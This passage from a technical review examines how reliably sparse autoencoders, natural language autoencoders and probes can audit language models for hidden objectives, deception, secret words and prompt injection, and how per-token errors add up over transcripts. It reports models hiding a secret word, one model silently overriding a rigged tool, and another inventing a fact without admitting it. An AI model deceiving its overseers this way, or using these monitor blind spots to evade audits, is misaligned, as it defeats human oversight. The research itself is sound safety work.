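Latent 1085 could still have mattered for some other reason, such as the meaning of the word. To rule this out, the researchers removed the probe's "starts with S" direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation. It no longer had an effect, so the information about the letter must have been in that component. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity to the probe of only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the S direction as latent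 6510 normally would.

The description "the word *short*" correctly predicts when latent 1085 fires but does not reveal any of this. A search of the dictionary for latents about first letters would not return latent 1085. Switching off latent 6510 to stop the model from using the letter S would leave that information intact for *short*.

### Measuring absorption

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter:

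absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens with that letter that the linear probe classifies correctly

A token counts as absorbed if it meets three conditions:

1. The probe classifies the token correctly, but all of the letter's main latents are silent on it. The main latents include any pieces found by the k-sparse probe, so an ordinary split does not count as absorption.
2. In an ablation, one latent has a clearly larger effect on the spelling than any other.
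3. That latent's direction has a cosine similarity of more than 0.025 with the probe.

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens as starting with S, the main latents do not activate on 120 of them, and 50 of those 120 meet the other two conditions. The absorption rate is 5%, even though the main latents miss 12% of the tokens.

The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. A token isn't counted if the main latent fires weakly, as in partial absorption. It also isn't counted if two or three latents share the absorbed direction, because no single one stands out. The ablation stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

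Even by this conservative measure, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones, where fewer latents are active per token. The rates are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe SAEs from 2024 and the most widely used benchmark has replaced the metric.

The replacement, in SAEBench, drops the ablation and looks at where the letter's direction comes from. For each token that the probe classifies correctly, Karvonen and colleagues add up how much of the probe's direction the main latents contribute (M) and how much other latents contribute (A). If the main latents fall short of the amount in the model's own activation and others make up some of the difference, the score is

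A / (A + M).

Otherwise the score is zero. If the main latents contribute 2 units and other latents contribute 8, the score is 0.8, whereas the 2024 rate would ignore the token because the main latents had fired. The final score is the average over all tokens. This version works at every layer and covers partial and shared absorption. The correction is substantial because in some SAEs most absorption cases were partial, shared or both.

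The new score may instead be too high. By default it counts any latent that contributes to the probe's direction, however slightly, so some of A could be coincidence. The score is therefore safer for comparing SAEs than for estimating how many cases a latent misses.

Both metrics also test only first letters, which few auditors care about. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts and reports partial and full absorption separately. Full absorption requires the main latents to be inactive and a single other latent to supply at least 40% of the direction.

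### Designs meant to reduce absorption

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which has several nested dictionaries, each trained to rebuild the activation without the latents outside it. A latent for a broad concept in the smallest dictionary therefore can't leave gaps for specialised latents in the larger dictionaries to fill.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs, and Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores. They report that hierarchical designs beat the rest by 30% to 40% on some measures, including absorption. When they enlarged the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. However, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations somewhat less accurately, and their advantage often disappears when more than 200 latents are active per token.

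Newer designs try to improve on this:

- Martin-Linares and Ling trained Matryoshka SAEs seven times in succession, each time keeping the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions. They then built new SAEs around the 197 latents that survived, and these had better absorption scores than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. However, the scores of their descriptions dropped sharply when few latents were active per token.
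- *C²R* adds a constraint to the training of a standard design. It reports the lowest absorption and splitting among methods that rebuild activations accurately, a group from which it excludes Matryoshka SAEs.

For standard designs, absorption still grows as dictionaries become larger and sparser, the same trend found in 2024. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports this in a new measurement averaged over all 26 letters. Description scores in SAEBench generally improve with dictionary size, so anyone who chooses an SAE by those scores will tend to pick a larger dictionary with more gaps.

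Making a dictionary less sparse reduces absorption but can also make its latents less precise. In the 2024 experiments, first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and the reverse in SAEs with many. The latents did not match the F1 of linear probes trained on labelled examples at any setting.

### Good descriptions, missing firings

Absorption tests need a concept with known answers, which most latents lack. Tian and colleagues avoid this requirement by using newly written passages to measure a latent's sensitivity, which is the share of those passages that make it fire.

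They applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents and found 1,347 latents with a description score of 0.9 or higher. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. So about 6% of the latents that look best by the usual standard miss at least half the cases they appear to cover. The description score correlates only weakly (0.24) with the share of new passages on which a latent fires.

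The result is reassuring for the other 94%, but the sample was favourable. Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens of text, and latents that often stopped firing when the examples were cut to short snippets. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they drew. The excluded latents respond to rarer concepts or need more context, and an auditor looking for something like deception may well depend on such latents.

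Sensitivity also falls as SAEs grow. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell with size in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. This suggests that preventing absorption would not remove all the misses.

A high sensitivity doesn't rule out absorption. If a language model writes ten passages with words that start with S, it may never use the word "short". The latent could then fire on all ten and get a perfect score, even though it doesn't fire on "short".

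### Latents that depend on the random seed

Training an SAE begins with random numbers generated from a seed. If another seed would have produced different latents, the boundaries of a given latent depend partly on chance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often this happens. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

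In this main experiment, 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The figures depend on the type of SAE, as a comparison at roughly equal sparsity shows:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance in the activations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (the basic penalty) | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one SAE trained for several levels of sparsity) | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |
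| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK (only the strongest latents fire) | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The SAEs that reconstruct activations most accurately are the least reproducible, so choosing an SAE on accuracy alone would favour latents that depend on the random seed.

The unstable latents matter less than you would expect from their number. They tend to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, and they fire less than half as often as stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the lower firing rate, and this still damaged the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did.

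Taken together, the directions of unstable latents span much the same region of activation space in every SAE, but SAEs trained with different seeds divide that region differently, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. The model does represent something there, so these latents aren't simply noise, but no single latent is the correct unit for it. An auditor who relies on one of them is relying on a division that would change with the seed.

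Stability doesn't guarantee good recall. The stability test compares the directions that latents add to the rebuilt activation, and absorption can leave the parent's direction unchanged. In the artificial data with four features, the latent for feature 0 had exactly the right direction and still missed a fifth of the feature's cases. It would pass the stability test if every seed produced that direction, even if the latents missed different cases from one seed to the next.

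### Why more data does not close the gaps

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that more training data did not consistently reduce absorption. They trained SAEs of several designs on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often had better absorption scores.

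More data should not remove these gaps, because the average penalty depends on how often the parent and child occur together and on the degree of absorption, not on the number of examples. With more data, the SAE can more reliably find the solution with the lowest penalty, but in that solution the parent feature misses some cases where the child occurs. A different kind of data might help with some pairs of concepts, because absorption was milder when the child sometimes occurred without its parent. It can't help with "short" and its initial S, which always occur together.

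More data makes latents more reproducible, up to a point. For one type of SAE, Ghosh and colleagues found that the share of latents with a close match in the 500-million-token reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for such a limit. They show that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents if, among other conditions, there is only one best set. That condition fails where several sets describe the same region equally well, and extra data doesn't determine which of them an SAE learns.

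Running a finished SAE on more text doesn't help either. Suppose a latent for words starting with S misses 5% of them. If the misses were random and independent, the chance of missing all ten occurrences of a word would be about one in ten trillion. But if the 5% consists of particular words and "short" is one of them, the latent will miss "short" every time. Recall is 95% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the misses are random or always fall on the same words.

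To find a fixed gap, researchers need test cases chosen without looking at when the latent fires. This is easy for first letters, because anyone can list the words that start with S and calculate recall for each one. For a concept such as deception, someone has to decide in advance which kinds to include, and the test will not reveal gaps in the kinds they leave out.

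## How accurate is a written reading of a single token?

Unlike an SAE, which is limited to the concepts in its dictionary, an NLA can describe anything that words can express, including things that appear in neither the text nor the activation. The evidence so far suggests that its description of a single token is usually reliable about the subject of a text but not about the details.

### How an NLA learns to write

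Both halves of an NLA begin as copies of the model under study. The first half, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes four or five short snippets about it. The second half, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the snippets and outputs a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair in two stages:

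1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at a random point and writes down what a language model might be thinking about there. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
2. In reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes new descriptions and the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector. The reward for a description is essentially −‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, so a description earns more the closer the two vectors are. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce the same distance.

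A further penalty keeps the verbaliser's text close to the style of the warm start, so that people can still read it. The fraction of variance explained measures progress. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. It is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

The reward doesn't measure whether a description matches the text, so a claim affects the reward only by changing the rebuilt vector. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an invented description of a state that occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", in which the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the two example words are enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the reward. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would lower the reward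 only if the new words moved the rebuilt vector away from the original activation.

A false claim can also earn a reward. Suppose a verbaliser always wrote "cat" for passages about dogs and "dog" for passages about cats. The reconstructor would learn the swap, and the pair would score as well as an accurate one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports codes of this kind in small NLAs trained on artificial stories, where a template fixes the true content of every text. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false claims. These claims had meaning only for the pair that trained together. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the parts of the template where a code had formed, while true claims continued to matter.

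Full-sized NLAs show less sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their snippets and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. That is good evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words, but weaker evidence against a code like the one with cats and dogs, because a false claim translated into French is still the same false claim.

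### Which claims turn out to be true

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on text like that used in pretraining. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the claims it could check against the text, judged whether each one was valid and rated how specific it was. The researchers call this judge generally reliable but say it sometimes miscategorizes claims.

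For the passage on Korean historical records, a thematic claim was that it concerns records of the Joseon dynasty. A more specific claim was that it mentions a historical figure named Jungjong, and the most specific claims gave details such as supposed quotations. The text supported thematic claims more often than specific details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage in some way.

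This pattern is partly expected, because a general claim rules out less, so it is harder to get wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the extreme case of "the model is processing text", which is true of every activation and tells the reader nothing. Identifying a theme correctly is useful only to the extent that the theme would be false of other texts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether repetition is a sign of truth. They obtained descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of the earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

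That doesn't make a recurring claim likely to be true. Suppose, for example, that 30 of 100 claims are true, and that 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones recur.

| | Recurs | Does not recur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| False | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

A reader who keeps only recurring claims raises precision from 30% to 56%. Nearly half of the claims they keep are still false, and they discard 12 of the 30 true claims.

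Claims that recur across nearby tokens may also be more accurate partly because they are more general. The theme of a text hardly changes over ten tokens, so claims about it have more chances to recur, and they tend to be true more often than specific claims. Neighbouring activations also encode much of the same context, so a passage that causes the verbaliser to make an error at one token can easily cause the same error at the next. Agreement among ten neighbouring descriptions is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent ones.

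Their remaining test used the reconstruction to look for signs that a claim was true. They deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the rebuilt activation became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends held on average but were noisy in individual transcripts, so the test is a weak check on any single claim.

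Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as a sign that the reconstructor can partly tell true claims from false ones. Šekrst and Geld think it responds instead to how close a claim is to what the activation encodes. True claims about a text are usually closest, related falsehoods are next, and unrelated ones are furthest away. Their reading explains why deleting a related falsehood does any damage. It also fits the finding that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. If the reward had strongly favoured truth, the rate should have fallen.

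*Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a stricter version of the test, which replaces a claim with a false alternative instead of deleting it. In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, this clearly worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The paper calls this a lower bound because reconstruction is also insensitive to real content. A control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true figure would be nearer 7 or 8%. Either way, the reconstruction depends on the gist and hardly on the details, since it survived paraphrasing but collapsed when the content words were masked.

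These tests cover only claims about the input text. Claims about what a model suspects or plans could be more accurate or less accurate.

### How a mostly false description can be informative

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured accuracy and usefulness separately in the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. They gave a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two jobs:

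- As a checker, it saw the text and the description, split the description into claims, and marked each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It skipped predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation.
- As a reader, it saw only the description and answered multiple-choice questions about the text, such as its topic, its sentiment, its tense or whether it contained a particular name. In a separate task, it picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates.

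| NLA for | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description these claims take up | Classification questions answered correctly | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on an automated checker, but its errors are unlikely to explain the first column. The checker would have had to reject more than half of all supported claims for the true rate in Gemma-3-27B to be 50% instead of 76%.

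The table's error rate and accuracy can both be high because the error rate is the share of claims that are false, while the accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. One true claim can be enough to answer a question. If a description makes ten claims and only the one about the topic is true, its error rate is 90%, but a reader can still name the topic.

False claims can also help a reader. One of the texts says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description refers to someone's actual name but gives three wrong ones: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These invented names help a reader correctly judge that the passage is about a person's name, but not work out what the name is.

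Many of the questions are also fairly easy, because knowing a text's general subject may be enough to answer them. Lek and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on three NLAs they had trained. They paired texts that share most of their words and, for each pair, wrote a question with a different answer in each text. In their example, the texts are "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question is who lent the book. Without a description, the reader did no better than chance. With the right description, the probability it assigned to the correct answer rose from 50% to roughly 70–80%, judging by the average gains late in training. So the descriptions carry some detail, but a user who relied on them for such questions would often be wrong.

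Further training doesn't reduce the rate of false claims. As the three NLAs got better at rebuilding activations, their descriptions became more useful, but they also contained a larger share of unsupported claims and more writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences. The correlation between reconstruction quality and an index of these two problems was 0.78 to 0.96. In Anthropic's own NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved.

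Lek and colleagues cite evidence that NLAs with different warm starts can reach similar reconstruction accuracy even though their descriptions differ in plausibility. A user therefore can't rely on the reconstruction score to tell whether an NLA started from sensible summaries or implausible ones.

### Identifying an activation and choosing the true account

An auditor often has to decide between two accounts of the same activation, for example whether a user is asking about trademark or copyright law. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* calls this task discrimination and contrasts it with identification, which means telling which activation a description belongs to and is the only one of the two tasks that training rewards.

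The paper's experiment with rival accounts used the reconstructor of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in place of a human reader. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into a vector, and the account whose vector was closest to the real activation scored highest. This should make the NLA look better than it would with a human reader, who never sees the activation and didn't train alongside the verbaliser.

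The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but only 60.2% of comparisons with accounts containing a single false claim (standard error 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations). The 95% confidence interval for the second result runs from 47% to 73%, which is consistent with either guessing or a modest ability to recognise the true account.

The angles between activations show why the second task is so hard. In one conversation, the false account differed from the true one by a single word, "copyright" instead of "trademark". The table gives the average effect of several changes on the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one, which was about 22 degrees before any change.

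| Change to the true account | Increase in the error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, all claims still true | 1.78° |
| Replaced with the account of another activation | 23.86° |

A true account in new words therefore worsens the reconstruction about 30 times as much as a false account in the original words. The reconstructor responds mainly to how much of the wording has changed.

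The 60.2% figure could make the NLA look worse than it is. The paper treats the NLA's own description as true and edits it to create the rival. But Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims in the released NLA for this model were unsupported or contradicted. If the claims chosen for editing were already false at that rate, most comparisons were between two false claims, and even a reader that always recognised a true claim would have won only about 54% of the time. The two studies used different texts, so the rate may not carry over. Still, we can't tell from the experiment whether the reconstructor ignores the truth or the description was mostly false before it was edited. Either would be a problem for someone who has to choose between trademark and copyright.

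### Proposed remedies

One possible remedy is to reward the verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depends on. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports two attempts at this. Both raised the score used in training but did not improve results on a separate check of the claims. The higher scores came from merging and repackaging sentences.

Lek and colleagues instead change what the reconstructor has to do. They show that the usual reward can ignore true and useful information. If activations have length 1, the lowest expected error for a given description is

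2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The four directions average to zero, so without a description the expected error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The verbaliser earns nothing for a true statement that halves the uncertainty.

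In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the real activation points right and the noisy copy lies between right and up. Without a description, the best guess is a direction between the two. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the guess moves toward right and the error falls. The reward adds up such errors over many levels of noise. In this example, "horizontal" raises the reward by about 0.69 nats compared with an empty description. This equals one bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives.

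| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: standard | Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy: standard | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Lek and colleagues trained the standard NLAs in this table themselves, so the error rates differ from those of the released versions. Flow-NLA cut the error rate by 9 to 17 percentage points and left classification accuracy about the same. That is real progress, but 61% to 73% of claims still fail the check, and the new reward doesn't use the text either. Lek and colleagues warn that it may still favour unsupported wording, and that other differences between the setups make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

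*Train the Model, Not the Reader* argues against trying to fix the NLA, because some details may not be in the activation at all. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B's activations were about three times less accurate on specific facts than on the gist. If the activation doesn't contain a detail, the verbaliser can only guess at it, and changing the verbaliser's reward won't help.

The paper's alternative, RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen content readable. While the model learns to predict text, small linear classifiers read one of its layers and try to recover that content, such as whether certain words have appeared. The model minimises

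prediction loss + w × classifier loss,

where w sets how much the second goal counts. In the artificial stories, new NLAs trained on such models stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The model's own predictions became worse by only 0.001 nats.

The result was weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. Of the words the NLA claimed were in the context, 44% to 46% were actually there, compared with about 6% without RECAP. A probe on the same activations was right about 80% of the time when it found a similar share of the words. A user who knows in advance what to look for would do better with the probe than with the prose. The probe can also check the prose. It separated the NLA's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

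RECAP covers only the content that someone chose before training, so it is a poor fit for the main attraction of NLAs, which can reveal something nobody thought to ask about. Adding RECAP to a finished model requires further training, and the content becomes harder to read again within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning unless the classifiers stay in place. RECAP also shows only what an activation stores, which the model may not use.

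### Is it sound to read for themes?

Until a remedy works at full scale, users have to decide what to do with descriptions that are largely false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and checking the details against the text. In their description of the line break in the carrot couplet, for example, all five snippets mention a rabbit, but only one mentions a white jacket and painting in the summer. A reader who keeps only what recurs will drop the jacket, even without knowing the poem.

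Lek and colleagues' results also support the practice when the theme is about the text. Their reader model was given neither the text nor the researchers' hypotheses, but it answered about four in five classification questions correctly, so the themes were in the descriptions and weren't just a hopeful researcher's interpretation.

The practice is riskier when the theme concerns the model's intentions. In one case, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 use a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone, but a more suspicious reader could have taken the same descriptions as evidence of deceit. A second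 method, which traces how a model's internal features affect its output, confirmed that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on it more than on the tool. That supports their account of where the answer came from but doesn't settle whether the model meant to mislead.

Šekrst and Geld object that the advice is sound "exactly where it is least needed". Auditors can easily test a theme about ordinary behaviour by other means, such as steering the model or searching its training data. But they may have no independent test for the themes they most want to find, such as a hidden objective or strategic deception.

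Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that NLAs have one advantage over tools that answer questions about an activation. Asking such a tool whether the model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer, while an NLA is given no question. This keeps the reader's expectations from influencing the description, but they can still influence which parts of it the reader believes.

A reader can limit that freedom by choosing the theme and a comparison before looking at the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to this when they studied five transcripts in which the model switched to a foreign language. They counted every mention of a language in the descriptions. Mentions of the language the model later switched to appeared well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the NLA had been naming languages at random, it would have mentioned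 the others too.

Agreement between readers is a weaker safeguard. In the study of whether a model recognises a test, two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their verdicts matched the automatic grader's 97% of the time. This shows that readers can agree on whether a description mentions a test, but it doesn't measure how often it is wrong to claim that the model believed it was being tested. An auditor needs that error rate to set a tolerance for the claim.

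## How do errors on single tokens add up over a transcript?

Auditors usually want to know something about a whole transcript, such as whether the model recognised a safety test. A tool that reads one token at a time doesn't produce this answer directly, so someone has to choose an aggregation rule to combine the token readings into one answer. With the same error rate on each token, a tool can wrongly flag two in five harmless transcripts under one rule and about one in seventy under another.

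The calculations below assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one token doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. Real errors often share a cause, which can change the results considerably.

### When one flag is enough

The simplest rule is "flag the transcript if any token is flagged". Let p be the false positive rate on a single token and n the number of tokens the tool reads. A harmless transcript passes only if all n tokens pass. Each token passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the false alarm rate for transcripts is

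1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 50, the rule wrongly flags 39.5% of harmless transcripts. With n = 500, it flags 99.3% of them.

When the chance of a false alarm on a transcript is small, it is close to n × p, the number of tokens read times the error rate per token. To keep false alarms to 1% of transcripts, a tool that reads 50 tokens per transcript can wrongly flag about one token in 5,000. A tool that reads 1,000 tokens per transcript can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000.

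The rule is good at catching weak signals. If the tool flags only 10% of tokens in transcripts that have the property, it still flags at least one of 50 tokens in 99.5% of those transcripts.

### Requiring several flags

A stricter rule flags a transcript only if the tool flags at least k tokens. The chance of exactly i flags among n tokens is

C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tokens from n. For a harmless transcript with p = 1% and n = 50, the chance is 60.5% for no flags, 30.6% for one and 7.6% for two. That leaves 1.4% for three or more. The same sum with 10% in place of 1% gives the detection rate.

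| Flags required among 50 tokens | Harmless transcripts flagged | Transcripts with the property flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 96.6% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 89% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 75% |

The tool misses 90% of the tokens where the property is present, but the three-flag rule still catches 89% of the transcripts that have the property. The rule works because those transcripts produce an average of five flags, while harmless ones produce an average of 0.5.

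The number of flags required has to increase with the number of tokens. If the tool reads 500 tokens, a harmless transcript produces five flags on average, and the three-flag rule wrongly flags 88% of harmless transcripts. A proportionally higher requirement of 30 flags produces almost no false alarms and catches over 99% of the transcripts with the property.

Measured rates can be less favourable than these. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. On text that was identical for every model, the model's own word appeared in the descriptions of 12% to 25% of tokens, and another model's word appeared in up to 2.8%. Suppose an auditor reads the descriptions of 50 such tokens at the least favourable rates, 12% and 2.8%. Accepting any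 word that appears at least once would produce a wrong word 76% of the time. Requiring at least five mentions would reduce this to 1.3% and still find the right word 73% of the time. If the right word appears at 25% of tokens, the five-mention rule would almost always find it.

### Averages and maxima

Many tools give each token a score instead of a flag, and users often combine the scores by taking their maximum or average.

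Errors add up the same way when a tool thresholds a transcript's highest token score as they do under the any-token rule, because the highest score exceeds the threshold exactly when at least one token's score does. Similarly, requiring three flagged tokens is the same as thresholding the third-highest score.

If the noise in each score is independent and has a standard deviation of σ, averaging n scores reduces that standard deviation to σ/√n, or about 0.14σ for 50 tokens. But averaging also dilutes the signal, because a property that raises the score by d on only m of the n tokens raises the average by m × d/n.

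The table compares the two rules on made-up scores for 50 tokens, with normally distributed noise (σ = 1). Each rule has a threshold at which it wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts.

| Tokens with a raised score | Rise on each | Detected by the average | Detected by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 17% | 97% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 55% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 97% | 22% |

In the first row, one token stands out, but the average rises by only 0.1, which is less than its noise. In the last row, every score rises slightly. The average detects this easily, but the maximum usually doesn't, because the highest of 50 harmless scores is typically above 2 anyway.

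Some rules fall between the two. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes one that averages the scores in a sliding window and takes the highest average, which suits a signal that lasts a sentence or two. Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the weights depend on the activations, so a probe can learn to ignore most of a transcript.

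Learning how to weight tokens can leave a verdict dependent on just one of them. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) compared ways of combining activations from short stories in small models. Plain averaging performed poorly, probably because it couldn't filter out uninformative tokens. A learned weighting often concentrated on a single token, so an error on that token could change the verdict.

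*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also compared the maximum with other rules, using probes trained on the last token of each text. Taking the maximum score over all tokens was worse than reading only the last token in all six cases, with a loss of up to 0.10 in AUROC for truthfulness. Averaging the scores made no significant difference. The paper attributes the loss to the probes, which transferred poorly from last tokens to other tokens. It did not test probes trained on all positions, so the result doesn't show that maxima are worse in general. It does show that p has to be measured on the kinds of token the rule will read, since a false positive rate measured on last tokens may be much too low for other tokens.

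### How many tokens carry the signal?

Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million NLA descriptions, one for every token in four datasets, and asked a language model whether each description mentioned the threat an auditor would be looking for. In the datasets on prompt injection, lying and secret words, only about 1% to 30% of descriptions mentioned the threat, depending on the dataset and model. In the fourth, a collection of hijacking attacks, 68% to 86% did, but that figure is inflated. The prompts in that dataset tell the model to protect an access code, so a description could count even when the model wasn't under attack.

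The signal can also be concentrated in one place. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of neighbouring tokens before giving them to an NLA, which makes long transcripts cheaper to read. They tried this on two tasks:

- In the first, the model was hiding a secret word. Descriptions named the word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else, so every widening of the window made the word harder to recover.
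- In the second, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and the model invented the missing fact without admitting it. Descriptions were about equally likely to reveal the invention at any token of the invented passage. Widening the window helped until it extended beyond the passage, and then made things worse.

No single window suits both tasks, and an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't tell in advance which window to use. Training an NLA on averaged activations improved its recovery of the secret word from wide windows, so this kind of training can offset part of the dilution.

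In the second task, about 1% of the descriptions of transcripts without an invented fact wrongly indicated one. That rate is a share of descriptions, and Bazzani and Mossing drew 48 descriptions for each window. If the errors were independent, an auditor who flagged a transcript when any of the 48 indicated an invented fact would wrongly flag about 38% of the transcripts that contain none.

An auditor can choose better tokens instead of changing the rule. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which descriptions would be relevant, using only a token's place in the conversation, such as whether it belongs to the user's message or to the formatting just before the reply. When they tested it on other transcripts where relevant descriptions were scarce, an average of 49% of the eight descriptions it selected per transcript were relevant, compared with 19% of eight random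 ones. If those rates held for every transcript, the chance of getting at least three relevant descriptions would rise from 18% to 84%.

Requiring more than one relevant description still lowers the success rate when an auditor reads only some of the tokens. On three datasets, reading the 5% of tokens chosen by the classifier turned up at least one relevant description 96% to 100% as often as reading every token. When Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant descriptions, the figure fell to 79% for prompt injection and 57% for secret words. The transcripts were short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens, so 5% often meant fewer than ten descriptions. These figures don't measure how often the same choice of tokens would raise a false alarm on a harmless transcript.

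### The arithmetic of evaluation awareness

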